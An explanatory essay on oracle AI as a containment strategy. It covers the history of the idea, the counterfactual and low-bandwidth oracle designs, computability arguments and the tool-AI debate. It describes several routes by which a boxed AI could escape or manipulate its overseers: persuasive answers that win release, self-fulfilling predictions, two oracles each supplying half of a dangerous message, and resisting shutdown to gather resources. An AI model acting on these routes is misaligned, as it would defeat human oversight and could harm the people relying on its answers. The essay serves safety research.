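# Oracle AI as a safety strategy: why containing a question-answering system is a social problem as well as a technical one

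## What an oracle AI is and why it was proposed

An oracle AI is an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. Researchers have discussed the idea since the early 2000s as a safer alternative to AI systems that act on their own, and it has had critics for just as long. People would ask the oracle about subjects such as medicine, engineering or economics, read its answers, and decide for themselves what to do.

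Proponents of oracle AI worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The best chess programs beat every grandmaster, and a superintelligence would hold a similar margin in science, planning, persuasion and most other fields. It would be very good at reaching its goals, including goals that its builders had specified badly. In *Thinking inside the box*, the main technical paper on the proposal, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) wrote that a general solution to this problem had proven considerably harder to find than expected. They studied the oracle as a narrower approach.

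### Oracles, tools, genies and sovereigns

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This exception matters because answers also have effects. For example, a doctor who reads one may change a prescription.

An agent AI chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A tool AI computes and displays options for a person to choose from and pursues no goal of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared the two in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. *Tools versus agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes his comparison. In it, both systems first calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given a data set, D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool tells its user what A is, what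 it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P. On this account, the calculation can be identical in the two systems, and they differ only in what happens to the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, disputed that this distinction is stable.

Some oracles are tools, but the two categories are not the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for two sorts of oracle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. One is a tool with no goals, and the other is a rational agent that can only answer questions. A person watching the screen might see no difference.

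Bostrom added two further types. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously to pursue open-ended and possibly long-range aims. A genie told to build a bridge would build it and stop. A sovereign in charge of a region's transport would decide for itself whether the region needed a bridge. A sovereign need not be as grand as the name suggests. Grace pointed out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as one, and so would any human being, if humans were artificial.

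Bostrom thought there was only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. He also saw little point in building a genie under heavy physical restraint, since its owners might do better to keep it from acting in the world and ask it for blueprints instead. He held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so the names describe different approaches to control rather than limits on what a system can do. Classifications vary for the same reason. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie, while Grace groups them with tools or with genies depending on whether they contain a goal-seeking agent. She preferred to use two scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how much say people keep in what it does.

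### Containment and two kinds of control

Containment, also called boxing or confinement, means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through approved channels. In some prison visiting rooms, for example, a glass wall separates prisoner and visitor, who talk by telephone. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to the 2012 article, describes the equivalent for a machine, which has no physical manipulators and which people can reach only by text message.

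"Oracle" describes what a system does, and containment is one way of making sure that it does nothing else. These are separate ideas, but Arbital notes that many people assume an oracle is kept in a box and treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles.

Containment is a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do, whatever its goals. A speed limiter on a lorry works this way, because it keeps the lorry within the limit however late the driver is. Motivation control shapes the system's goals so that it has no reason to cause harm. A driver who keeps to the limit even on an empty road, because she does not want to hurt anyone, does not need a limiter. Most proposals for oracles combine the two methods.

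Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also make three assumptions about how the machine is built. It occupies a limited region of space so that it can be physically contained, which rules out a program spread over thousands of rented servers. Its operators can reset it to an earlier state, erasing whatever it has learned or planned since. Its background knowledge sits in a separate, read-only module. This makes resetting practical, because the operators can clear the part that reasons without losing that knowledge.

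### Five test cases

A system is an oracle if its answers are its only effect on the world and a person decides whether to act on them. The second condition follows from the first, because an answer that directly sets off a machine does more than inform.

A search engine meets both. It returns a list of links and the user picks one, which makes it a tool as well. For this reason, a commenter in Grace's reading group classed Google's search engine as an oracle, alongside the pocket calculator, Bostrom's example of a narrow but superhuman oracle. But a search engine is not contained. Its crawlers request pages from other people's servers around the clock, and the whole system is permanently connected to the internet. This causes little concern because a crawler has no plans of its own, but it shows that a product can look like an oracle to its users while interacting with the world in other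 ways.

Satellite-navigation assistants display routes and travel times but leave the driving to the driver, so they meet both conditions for an oracle and also count as tools. The same commenter classed them as genies, presumably because they take a command, such as a home address, and then wait for the next one, but they do not carry the command out. When the same route calculation moves a self-driving car, the combined system is an agent.

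Armstrong suggests an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It satisfies the two conditions more strictly than any other example here, because a choice among three replies carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. However, it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it displays no alternatives and gives no reasons. A reader also cannot tell from a bare "yes" whether the system has a goal.

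A chatbot that only writes text to its user is an oracle. With a web browser, it no longer meets the requirement that answers be its only effect, because even reading a page sends a request to someone's server, and the address in that request can carry information out. A browser that can fill in forms can also order goods or send messages. If the user has to approve every click, a person still decides what happens, though a user who has already approved dozens of clicks may barely consider the next one. If the chatbot chooses its own clicks to finish a task, it is an agent.

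The last case is an oracle whose answers a machine carries out automatically. Suppose a company asks an oracle each morning what stock to order, connects the replies to its purchasing software, and feeds the sales figures into the next morning's question. The oracle's code is unchanged, and it still only answers questions. But the whole arrangement fails both conditions and matches Karnofsky's definition of an agent, since it calculates an action and executes it. Turning a question-answering system into an agent in this way is called conversion. Because conversion needs no technical breakthrough and no cooperation from the system, a definition of "oracle" has to cover the surrounding arrangement as well as the program.

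### Where the idea came from

The word "oracle" was applied to advanced machines before oracle AI was proposed as a safety strategy. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) called the machines he foresaw "futuristic oracles" and expected them to tackle the hardest problems of science and offer political and economic suggestions. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He did not have containment in mind; his machines would communicate with one another and house the "brains" of simpler robots that took orders from people.

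Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He called it the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". This condition is close to the later debate about oracle AI because it relies on the machine to answer a question about its own containment.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge discussed an early version of the proposal. He reported the view of Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines. Vinge rejected both methods. To argue against confinement, he asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times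 more slowly. A minute of the masters' time would give the prisoner nearly two years to think, and Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous model.

Around 2005, a message titled *Re: Passive AI* on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, described "the Oracle" much as the term is used now. Its goal would be to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and to print the result on ten pages. The writer thought people might ask it for cancer drugs, or for advice on whether and how to build something more ambitious. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the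 name "Oracle AI", while the EA Forum's entry of the same title qualifies the credit with "apparently". Bostrom did take an early interest in the idea. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under his own 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness* that Bostrom thought the concept might be important, so he reconsidered it every year or so to see how much safety it would provide.

The 2012 paper brought the discussion into a peer-reviewed journal, *Minds and Machines*, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In the companion paper, Armstrong argued that oracles are also preferable because they are easier to specify. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want a safe autonomous AI to have their own values, which take a very long description. They could all agree, however, that a safe oracle is a machine that stays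 in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong used Kolmogorov complexity, a computer science measure that is roughly the length of the shortest complete description of a thing, to conclude that safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle.

Armstrong did not want readers to take the figure too literally, and the comparison leaves out that a short description can still be hard to write. He notes that anyone who tried to program the rule "stay in the box" would have to define where the machine is, how time passes, and which copies or near-copies of its code count as the same machine, all in terms the machine understood as people do. Still, the argument gives a good reason to think an oracle is the easier of two hard targets.

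### Why a system might resist its limits

Unlike a pocket calculator, an oracle might resist the limits placed on it if it wants something. A system wants something, in this sense, if it chooses actions by how well their results score on some measure. This does not require feelings. Suppose the measure is the number of questions it answers correctly. More computing power or data would raise the score, and a system that is switched off answers nothing. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown therefore help the system reach its goal, even though neither is part of the goal, and limits on the system hinder both.

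Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that question-answering already involves goals of this kind. A system has to plan what to find out, pick a correct answer from among a vast number of wrong ones and, if it is to become very capable, improve its own code. The LessWrong entry takes this reasoning to its extreme with an oracle that works out that it could answer more accurately by turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware.

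This reasoning applies only to a system that treats the outside world as a means to better answers and has some way of affecting it. One participant in the 2008 discussion replied to Yudkowsky that a program could take in data, update a table of probabilities and halt, without pursuing goals any more than file-compression software does. The five-second limit in the mailing-list version also removes the reason to seek more resources, because a system that gets credit only for one answer, due almost at once from fixed circuits, gains nothing from a larger computer next year. Its writer said the limit would help only if someone found safe rules for specifying it. Where the reasoning does apply, removing the system's physical means of acting is not enough. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) expect most oracles to have a motive for gaining control through the content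 of their answers.

### Two questions

Vinge's objections to Drexler raise two questions that discussions of oracle AI often conflate. The first is whether a single developer can contain a single system, which depends mostly on engineering and psychology: what the machine can access, what its goals are, and how its answers influence the people who read them.

The other question is whether every developer will choose to contain its system. Any developer can release its system, that is, deliberately let it act outside containment, and an oracle is slow because it waits for people to read and approve its advice. In the 2008 discussion, one commenter predicted that the builders of an advice-only machine would be overrun by an army of robots made by someone with a different strategy. Kaj Sotala later developed this point into a full argument. Better containment of the first developer's oracle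 would not prevent this, because the robots would come from another developer that never contained its system.

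## Whether one developer can keep an oracle contained

A developer can disconnect an oracle from every network, but its answers will still influence what people do. Engineers who ask it whether a cracked bridge is safe, for example, will close the bridge or keep it open depending on the reply. The developer can't block this influence without preventing the oracle from answering questions, which is its purpose.

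The philosopher David Chalmers made a general version of this point in 2010. He considered a plan to develop advanced AI inside a simulated world, where researchers could study its behaviour before giving it any access to the real one. In the ideal case, which he called a leakproof singularity, nothing would get out of the simulation. But researchers who observe a simulation learn from it, and what they learn affects what they do next. If they see its inhabitants build a better battery, for example, they can build one themselves. A fully leakproof system is therefore one that nobody can observe. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, takes up Chalmers's related point that a machine with no knowledge of the real world cannot help with any real-world problem.

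Chalmers still thought virtual worlds were worth using for early systems, because partial isolation is safer than none. Containment is then a matter of degree, so a developer has to decide how much influence from the system to accept and look for ways to make that influence harmless.

### The verdict of the 2012 paper

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed methods of controlling an oracle in their 2012 paper and found the results discouraging overall. They recommended physical limits, such as isolating the hardware, for every oracle, but considered them insufficient because the oracle's answers still reach people. In informal role-play experiments, people playing a confined AI sometimes talked their guards into releasing them.

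Limits on information restrict what the system can learn and what it can tell people. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) includes one example in its summary of the field, which is to reset the oracle after each question so that it cannot manipulate someone gradually over many answers. The 2012 paper gave a mixed verdict on these limits and warned in particular against trusting a simulated world to confine a superintelligence.

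They thought motivation control was potentially promising, but that developers would need to understand AI systems' motivations much better before relying on it.

Despite these verdicts, the three concluded that keeping an oracle contained and accurate is a strictly simpler problem than making AI safe in general. A developer that had solved the general problem could tell its safe AI to stay in a box and answer questions accurately, which would solve the oracle problem too. Developers can also use many physical and informational limits on a boxed system that would not work on an unboxed one.

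In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) named confinement and oracle AI among the five most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred systems that learn human values or have a human-like architecture.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can change the world through its answers without trying to escape. Suppose newspapers report an oracle's forecast that a certain bank will fail within a month. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as forecast. If the oracle had forecast that the bank would survive, the depositors might have left their money where it was, and that forecast would have been correct too. Each would be a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because people read it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would score equally well with either forecast, so the reward gives it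 no reason to choose the one that is better for the depositors.

Forecasts of quantities can have the same effect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), another version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describes fictional companies whose profits depend partly on an oracle's forecast. Once the forecast is public, a company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low.

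An oracle that learned from its published forecasts would correct this error by raising its forecast. The only forecast that matches its own result is 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The oracle would then be perfectly accurate, and the company would earn 75% more than it would have without any forecast. That would please this company's owners, but the same mechanism could favour a harmful outcome if that outcome were easier to predict. A system that sought the highest score would have a reason to cause that outcome, although whether training produces such systems is a separate question.

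### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design in which the oracle gains nothing from people's reactions to its answers. They made the pessimistic assumptions that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it seeks the highest reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, which would earn it more than anything else. An ordinary oracle would give the answer that gets it released. The developers could remove this motive by ending the episode, with no reward, before anyone reads the answer, but then the oracle would have no reason to answer correctly.

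The counterfactual oracle gets round this problem by scoring a small, random selection of answers that nobody reads. Each episode, meaning one question and everything up to the final reward, has five steps:

1. People ask for the value of some quantity, F, that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
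3. A random draw determines whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding an erasure event, E.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score.
5. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

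The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the score.

The score has to follow a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of F, its average over all possible outcomes. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose a price is equally likely to end at 0 or at 10. An answer of 5 is off by 5 in both cases and scores −25. An answer of 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −50, so exaggerating lowers the oracle's average score.

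Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general formula for such rules, S = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any smooth curve that bends upwards and g′ is its slope. If the oracle answers o, its score is the height at F of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Its average score is the height of that line at the expected value of F. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so the average score is highest when o equals the expected value of F.

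Since I_E is zero whenever people read the answer, only the hidden episodes affect the oracle's reward. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer influences no one, so the oracle cannot raise its score with a self-fulfilling prediction. It also gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because the reward is already fixed at zero when they read its message.

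Suppose a farmers' association puts 1,000 questions about crop prices to a counterfactual oracle, with a 1% chance of hiding each answer. On average, 10 answers stay hidden, and the automatic system scores them. The farmers read the other 990, which don't count towards the oracle's score. One question is about the price of wheat at harvest. Without a forecast, the price would be $240 a tonne. But if the farmers read a forecast of $240, they would plant more wheat and the price would fall to $220.

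If the answer is hidden, 240 has a squared error of 0, while 220 has a squared error of 400. Because there is a 1% chance of hiding, answering 220 has an expected loss of 4. The oracle therefore does best by answering 240, even though there is a 99% chance that the farmers will read this answer and make it wrong.

If answers are rarely hidden, few questions go unanswered, but the oracle learns slowly because it gets feedback only from the hidden episodes. With a 1% chance of hiding, it would need about 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored examples.

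Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network with 128 internal units, which forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecasts, but making a forecast public changed the company's profit. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not, because it continued to predict what each company would have made if nobody had read the forecast. When forecasts were public, actual profits were therefore 30% higher than predicted. A network this simple could not manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates what the reward trains a system to predict but gives no evidence about how a far more capable system would behave.

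The design works only for questions about outcomes that will occur, and that a machine can measure, even if nobody reads the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment in the hidden episodes. Requests for original plans or designs usually fail because people cannot try out a design they are not allowed to read. The oracle also cannot predict what will happen once people know its forecast. If wheat will sell for $240 when nobody reads the forecast but $220 when everyone does, the oracle will answer $240, even if farmers need the second figure.

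People also cannot recover a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle anticipated this, it would forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and forecasts would again influence outcomes.

The counterfactual oracle is a form of motivation control. It leaves the system free to write anything but removes the reward for manipulation. It therefore works only if the oracle cannot influence the automatic scoring and seeks the reward its designers specified.

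### Short answers and the low-bandwidth oracle

Developers can also use capability control to limit what the oracle can write. The strictest limit allows it a single "yes" or "no", which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. A series of such answers can convey much more information. Suppose a government has a numbered list of plans and asks the oracle whether the best one is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the list, so ten answers can select one plan out of 1,024, and 20 can select one out of 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Armstrong's oracle can also reply "undetermined", so 13 answers would be enough for a list that long, because they have 1,594,323 (3¹³) possible combinations.

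An oracle that chooses from a list written by the government can still give answers no human thought of, because a list can include every possible text of a given length. Computers commonly store a character as eight binary digits, so 8,000 yes/no answers can spell out any text of 1,000 characters. Limiting each answer slows the oracle down, but its influence depends on the total number of answers people read and act on.

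Armstrong and O'Rourke accounted for this in their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle. The developers first list the permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the system's release. If they want the oracle to answer in ordinary text, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle picks an answer from the list. People read the answer, act on it, and reward the oracle according to what happens, and then the episode ends.

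For example, the oracle might be given a list of five companies and asked which one's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the oracle's choice. The oracle gets 1 for choosing the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

The developers must design the oracle to maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it maximized reward over many questions, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Two oracles could also do this. Suppose the developers consider messages of five binary digits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten digits. They might ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five, and each could supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent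 this, the developers have to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. The design therefore works best for problems that people can divide into parts and check separately.

The low-bandwidth oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions because people read every answer. If investors buy whichever share it names, any of several of the five companies might come first because the oracle chose it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer does not depend on which answer is announced, such as which of five comets will pass closest to Earth.

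In return, the design can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle cannot. To find the most promising of several research projects, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random. The funder could judge the results itself, and would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The main weakness is that the developers have to know which messages are safe to put on the list of permitted answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for estimating how short a dangerous message could be.

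### An oracle that only proves theorems

Both designs gain safety by limiting which questions the oracle can answer. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this trade-off to its limit in an imaginary conversation. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Each time Bob points out a danger, she restricts it further, until it may only write proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs use Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. A separate program checks each proof, which no person ever sees, and reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not.

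Bob agrees that this system might work. To check a proof, a program only has to confirm that each line follows from the axioms or earlier lines. However intelligent the oracle is, it cannot produce a valid proof of a statement that has none. It could withhold a proof, so a 0 does not establish that a theorem is unprovable. But people can rely on a 1 as long as the checking program has no flaws.

Bob then objects that the oracle has become useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and argues that it could advance mathematics further than people would in 200 years. Bob answers that this would not help with the danger that worries him most, that someone will build a superintelligence without such restrictions. Researchers who work on that danger spend most of their time deciding what to prove, and he estimates that the oracle would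 have put them only a week or a month ahead. Alice could let the oracle suggest theorems or outline a design for a safe AI, but people would then be reading long, original messages from it again, which the restrictions were meant to prevent.

Bob sets a very high standard for usefulness. By ordinary standards, a reliable source of proofs would be valuable, including for AI safety. Sarma and Hay suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove that parts of an AI system work as intended. They regard computer algebra systems, which solve equations and calculate integrals, as primitive mathematical oracles. They want to combine these systems with theorem provers, which check each step against a set of axioms. But they also warn that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in a mathematical oracle to give users answers that are hard to verify.

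Yudkowsky's conversation describes only one oracle, which is close to perfectly safe but cannot do the job he most wanted done. It does not rule out that an oracle with fewer restrictions, though still more than an ordinary adviser has, could be both safe enough and useful enough.

### What the computability result proves

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that containment is impossible, whatever the oracle's design. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2016). It builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no algorithm can solve this problem for every program and input.

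Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control procedure stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The procedure needs a test that can determine, in a finite time, whether running any given program on any given input would cause harm. To prove that no such test exists, they construct a program that runs another program, T, on an input, I, and does something harmful once T stops. The combined program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the test would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

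This proof shows that no single test works for all programs, but a developer who wants to contain an oracle has only one program to assess, and the proof does not rule out showing that that program is harmless. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "yes" and then stops will stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them for every size. When the preprint appeared, mathematicians still did not know whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases and confirmed that the longest any of these programs runs before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. Even tiny programs can take decades to analyse, but people can sometimes settle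 individual cases of a problem that no algorithm solves in general.

The definition of "containable" is also stricter than a developer needs, because it requires the control procedure to let every harmless program act. A cautious developer can drop this requirement and run only programs it has shown to be safe, although it will then reject some harmless ones. A physical box does not depend on predicting what a program will do. The proof itself relies on isolation when it assumes that running T harms nobody because T has no contact with the outside world.

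Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling programs. But they argue that these verification methods would be useless for a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to expect verification to be very difficult, but it doesn't prove that verification is impossible, since people can write simple, predictable programs in a general-purpose language too.

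Publicity about the paper obscured this distinction. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, correctly explains that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would cause harm, but its headline is a much stronger claim. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

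Fox argues that the result also depends on what containment means. Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result, covers properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. Under Fox's definition, a contained machine must also avoid revealing dangerous information while it computes. A machine that wrote a secret in its memory and then erased it would fail if anyone could watch the memory, even if its final output were harmless. Because one machine can be contained while another with the same outputs is not, Rice's theorem does not settle whether an algorithm could identify all the contained ones. Fox accepts that the original conclusion follows from the original definition, and he suspects that no algorithm could identify all the contained machines under his definition either.

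Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the general result that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour, but they look for systems that avoid this limit. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they recommend an architecture that guarantees the system will stop, and they argue that developers can build provably aligned systems from components already proven to be aligned. A fixed time limit, like the five seconds in the mailing-list proposal, is the simplest way to guarantee that a program stops, although a program that stops on time can still give a harmful answer.

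In a recent preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the impossibility argument to the class of all finite hardware configurations. This matters because the halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems while avoiding every mistake, approving every safe system and finishing in a practical amount of time. This leaves open a method that makes no mistakes but fails to approve some safe systems. A developer could use such a method and run only the systems that pass, but those might be too simple to design a new drug or a better power station.

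## Whether a question-answering system stays a tool

Most of the methods above try to stop an oracle from pursuing any goals of its own. A highly capable system with no goals would have no reason to manipulate its readers or escape. Holden Karnofsky proposed building such systems in 2012, and a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since developed the idea in much more detail. Whether either proposal succeeds depends on how training shapes the system and how people use its answers.

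### Karnofsky's map program

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as his model of a tool. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings and look at another. The program plans routes far better than its users do, but it has no goal that tricking them would serve.

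Karnofsky argued that if software calculates and acts in separate steps, programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display the result. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this. For example, Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each instead of speaking one aloud. Karnofsky expected general AI to allow this too, though he was less confident.

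Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which he had seen discussed as an agent trapped in a box. His tool had no motives, so he thought it needed no box. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately.

Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would still need to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, explain to its users what to collect and why. Others expected general AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky suggested that programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and take a new, better tool from it.

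He also believed that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them. A team that released an agent with supposedly safe goals would get only one attempt. With a tool, people could examine its predictions and run experiments before anyone acted on a large scale. The tool wouldn't need to be flawless, because the experiments could catch its mistakes.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but denied that it was obviously safe or that it would eliminate the hard work of making AI safe. He found problems in both of Karnofsky's steps, the calculation and the display.

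A road network is small enough for standard search methods to find a good route. An open-ended problem, such as curing a disease, has far more possible plans than any computer could examine, so the system has to choose which ones to consider. The plan it returns depends on that choice as well as on the scoring rule. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, for which it took people 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by doing new mathematics and inventing new software. A tool that was better than people at such problems would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which makes its behaviour much harder to predict than a route planner's.

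The display step is difficult because good plans can be hard to explain. If someone asks a chess computer why a pawn has to move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool prints a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein cures cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm this by reading the sequence and have to take the answer on trust.

Programmers could respond by rewarding explanations that users understand, but the system would then choose explanations by their predicted effect on the reader, making the reader's mind part of what it optimises. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. If the tool were instead scored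 on whether the outcome was good by its own measure, it might give people false information that led them to that outcome.

If nobody can check a system's plan, human approval adds little safety, and following the plan is about as risky as letting the system act. However, a plan is sometimes much easier to check than to find. Hardly anyone could find a 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube unaided, but anyone can confirm one by making the moves. A new protein is harder to check, although researchers can begin with cells in a dish. A plan to reorganise a country's economy may have no realistic small-scale test. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for advice that people can test only by following it.

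He also thought Karnofsky had a selective picture of software. People notice programs that offer them suggestions, but most code acts automatically. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Waiting for human approval is often not worthwhile. The essayist Gwern Branwen later turned this point into an economic argument against tools.

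### What they still disputed

In the comments that followed, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by suggesting that an efficient approximation of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, could be run as a tool. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, which are strings of 0s and 1s. Its programmers would not know whether its internal hypotheses described atoms, people or something unrecognisable, so they could not ask it what a plan would do to people.

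Karnofsky answered that Google Maps also works from limited inputs and does not think the way he does, yet its engineers built a display he can understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in a million-dollar competition to predict Netflix users' film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, which made it hard to tell why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out.

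Participants in the debate over tool AI never settled whether general AI would resemble ordinary software, or whether engineers could make its reasoning clear to users. They also disagreed about whether developers should prove a design safe before running it or learn about it by testing it as a tool.

Modern machine learning weakens Karnofsky's argument about separate steps. He allowed that some routes to general AI, such as copying a human mind without understanding how it works, might rule out a tool mode. A large neural network partly resembles this exception, because programmers choose its training data and decide where its output goes, but training shapes the calculation in between. They can still leave out the instruction to act, but they can no longer infer much from this about what happens inside the network.

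### Three meanings of "not an agent"

"Not an agent" can refer to three different properties:

- **No actuators.** The system can affect the world only through its answers.
- **No acquired goals.** Training has not given the system a tendency to choose outputs for the results they bring about.
- **No internal planning.** The system produces its output without comparing possible courses of action and their consequences.

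A text-only chatbot cannot act physically, but it may still have acquired a goal. If its developers train it on users' ratings, and users rate answers more highly when they agree with them, training will favour flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites this sycophancy as a current example of misalignment. Sycophancy can harm vulnerable users by confirming dangerous beliefs.

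Karnofsky's map program has no acquired goals, because programmers wrote its scoring rule by hand. It still plans, since all it does is compare routes.

A car's stability control does no internal planning. It applies a fixed formula to its sensor readings. However, it has actuators, because it brakes the wheels without the driver's approval.

Karnofsky wanted a system without actuators and expected it to have no goals either, while Yudkowsky argued that a very capable tool would need to plan. These positions are compatible, because a system could plan well without acquiring a goal. It is harder to say whether developers can train a system to be that capable without also giving it goals.

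### How Scientist AI works

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains observations but does not act on them. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The calculation follows Bayes' rule. Each theory, T, starts with a prior probability, P(T), which is higher for simpler theories. The system then weights the theory by how well it predicts the data, D:

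P(T | D) ∝ P(T) · P(D | T)

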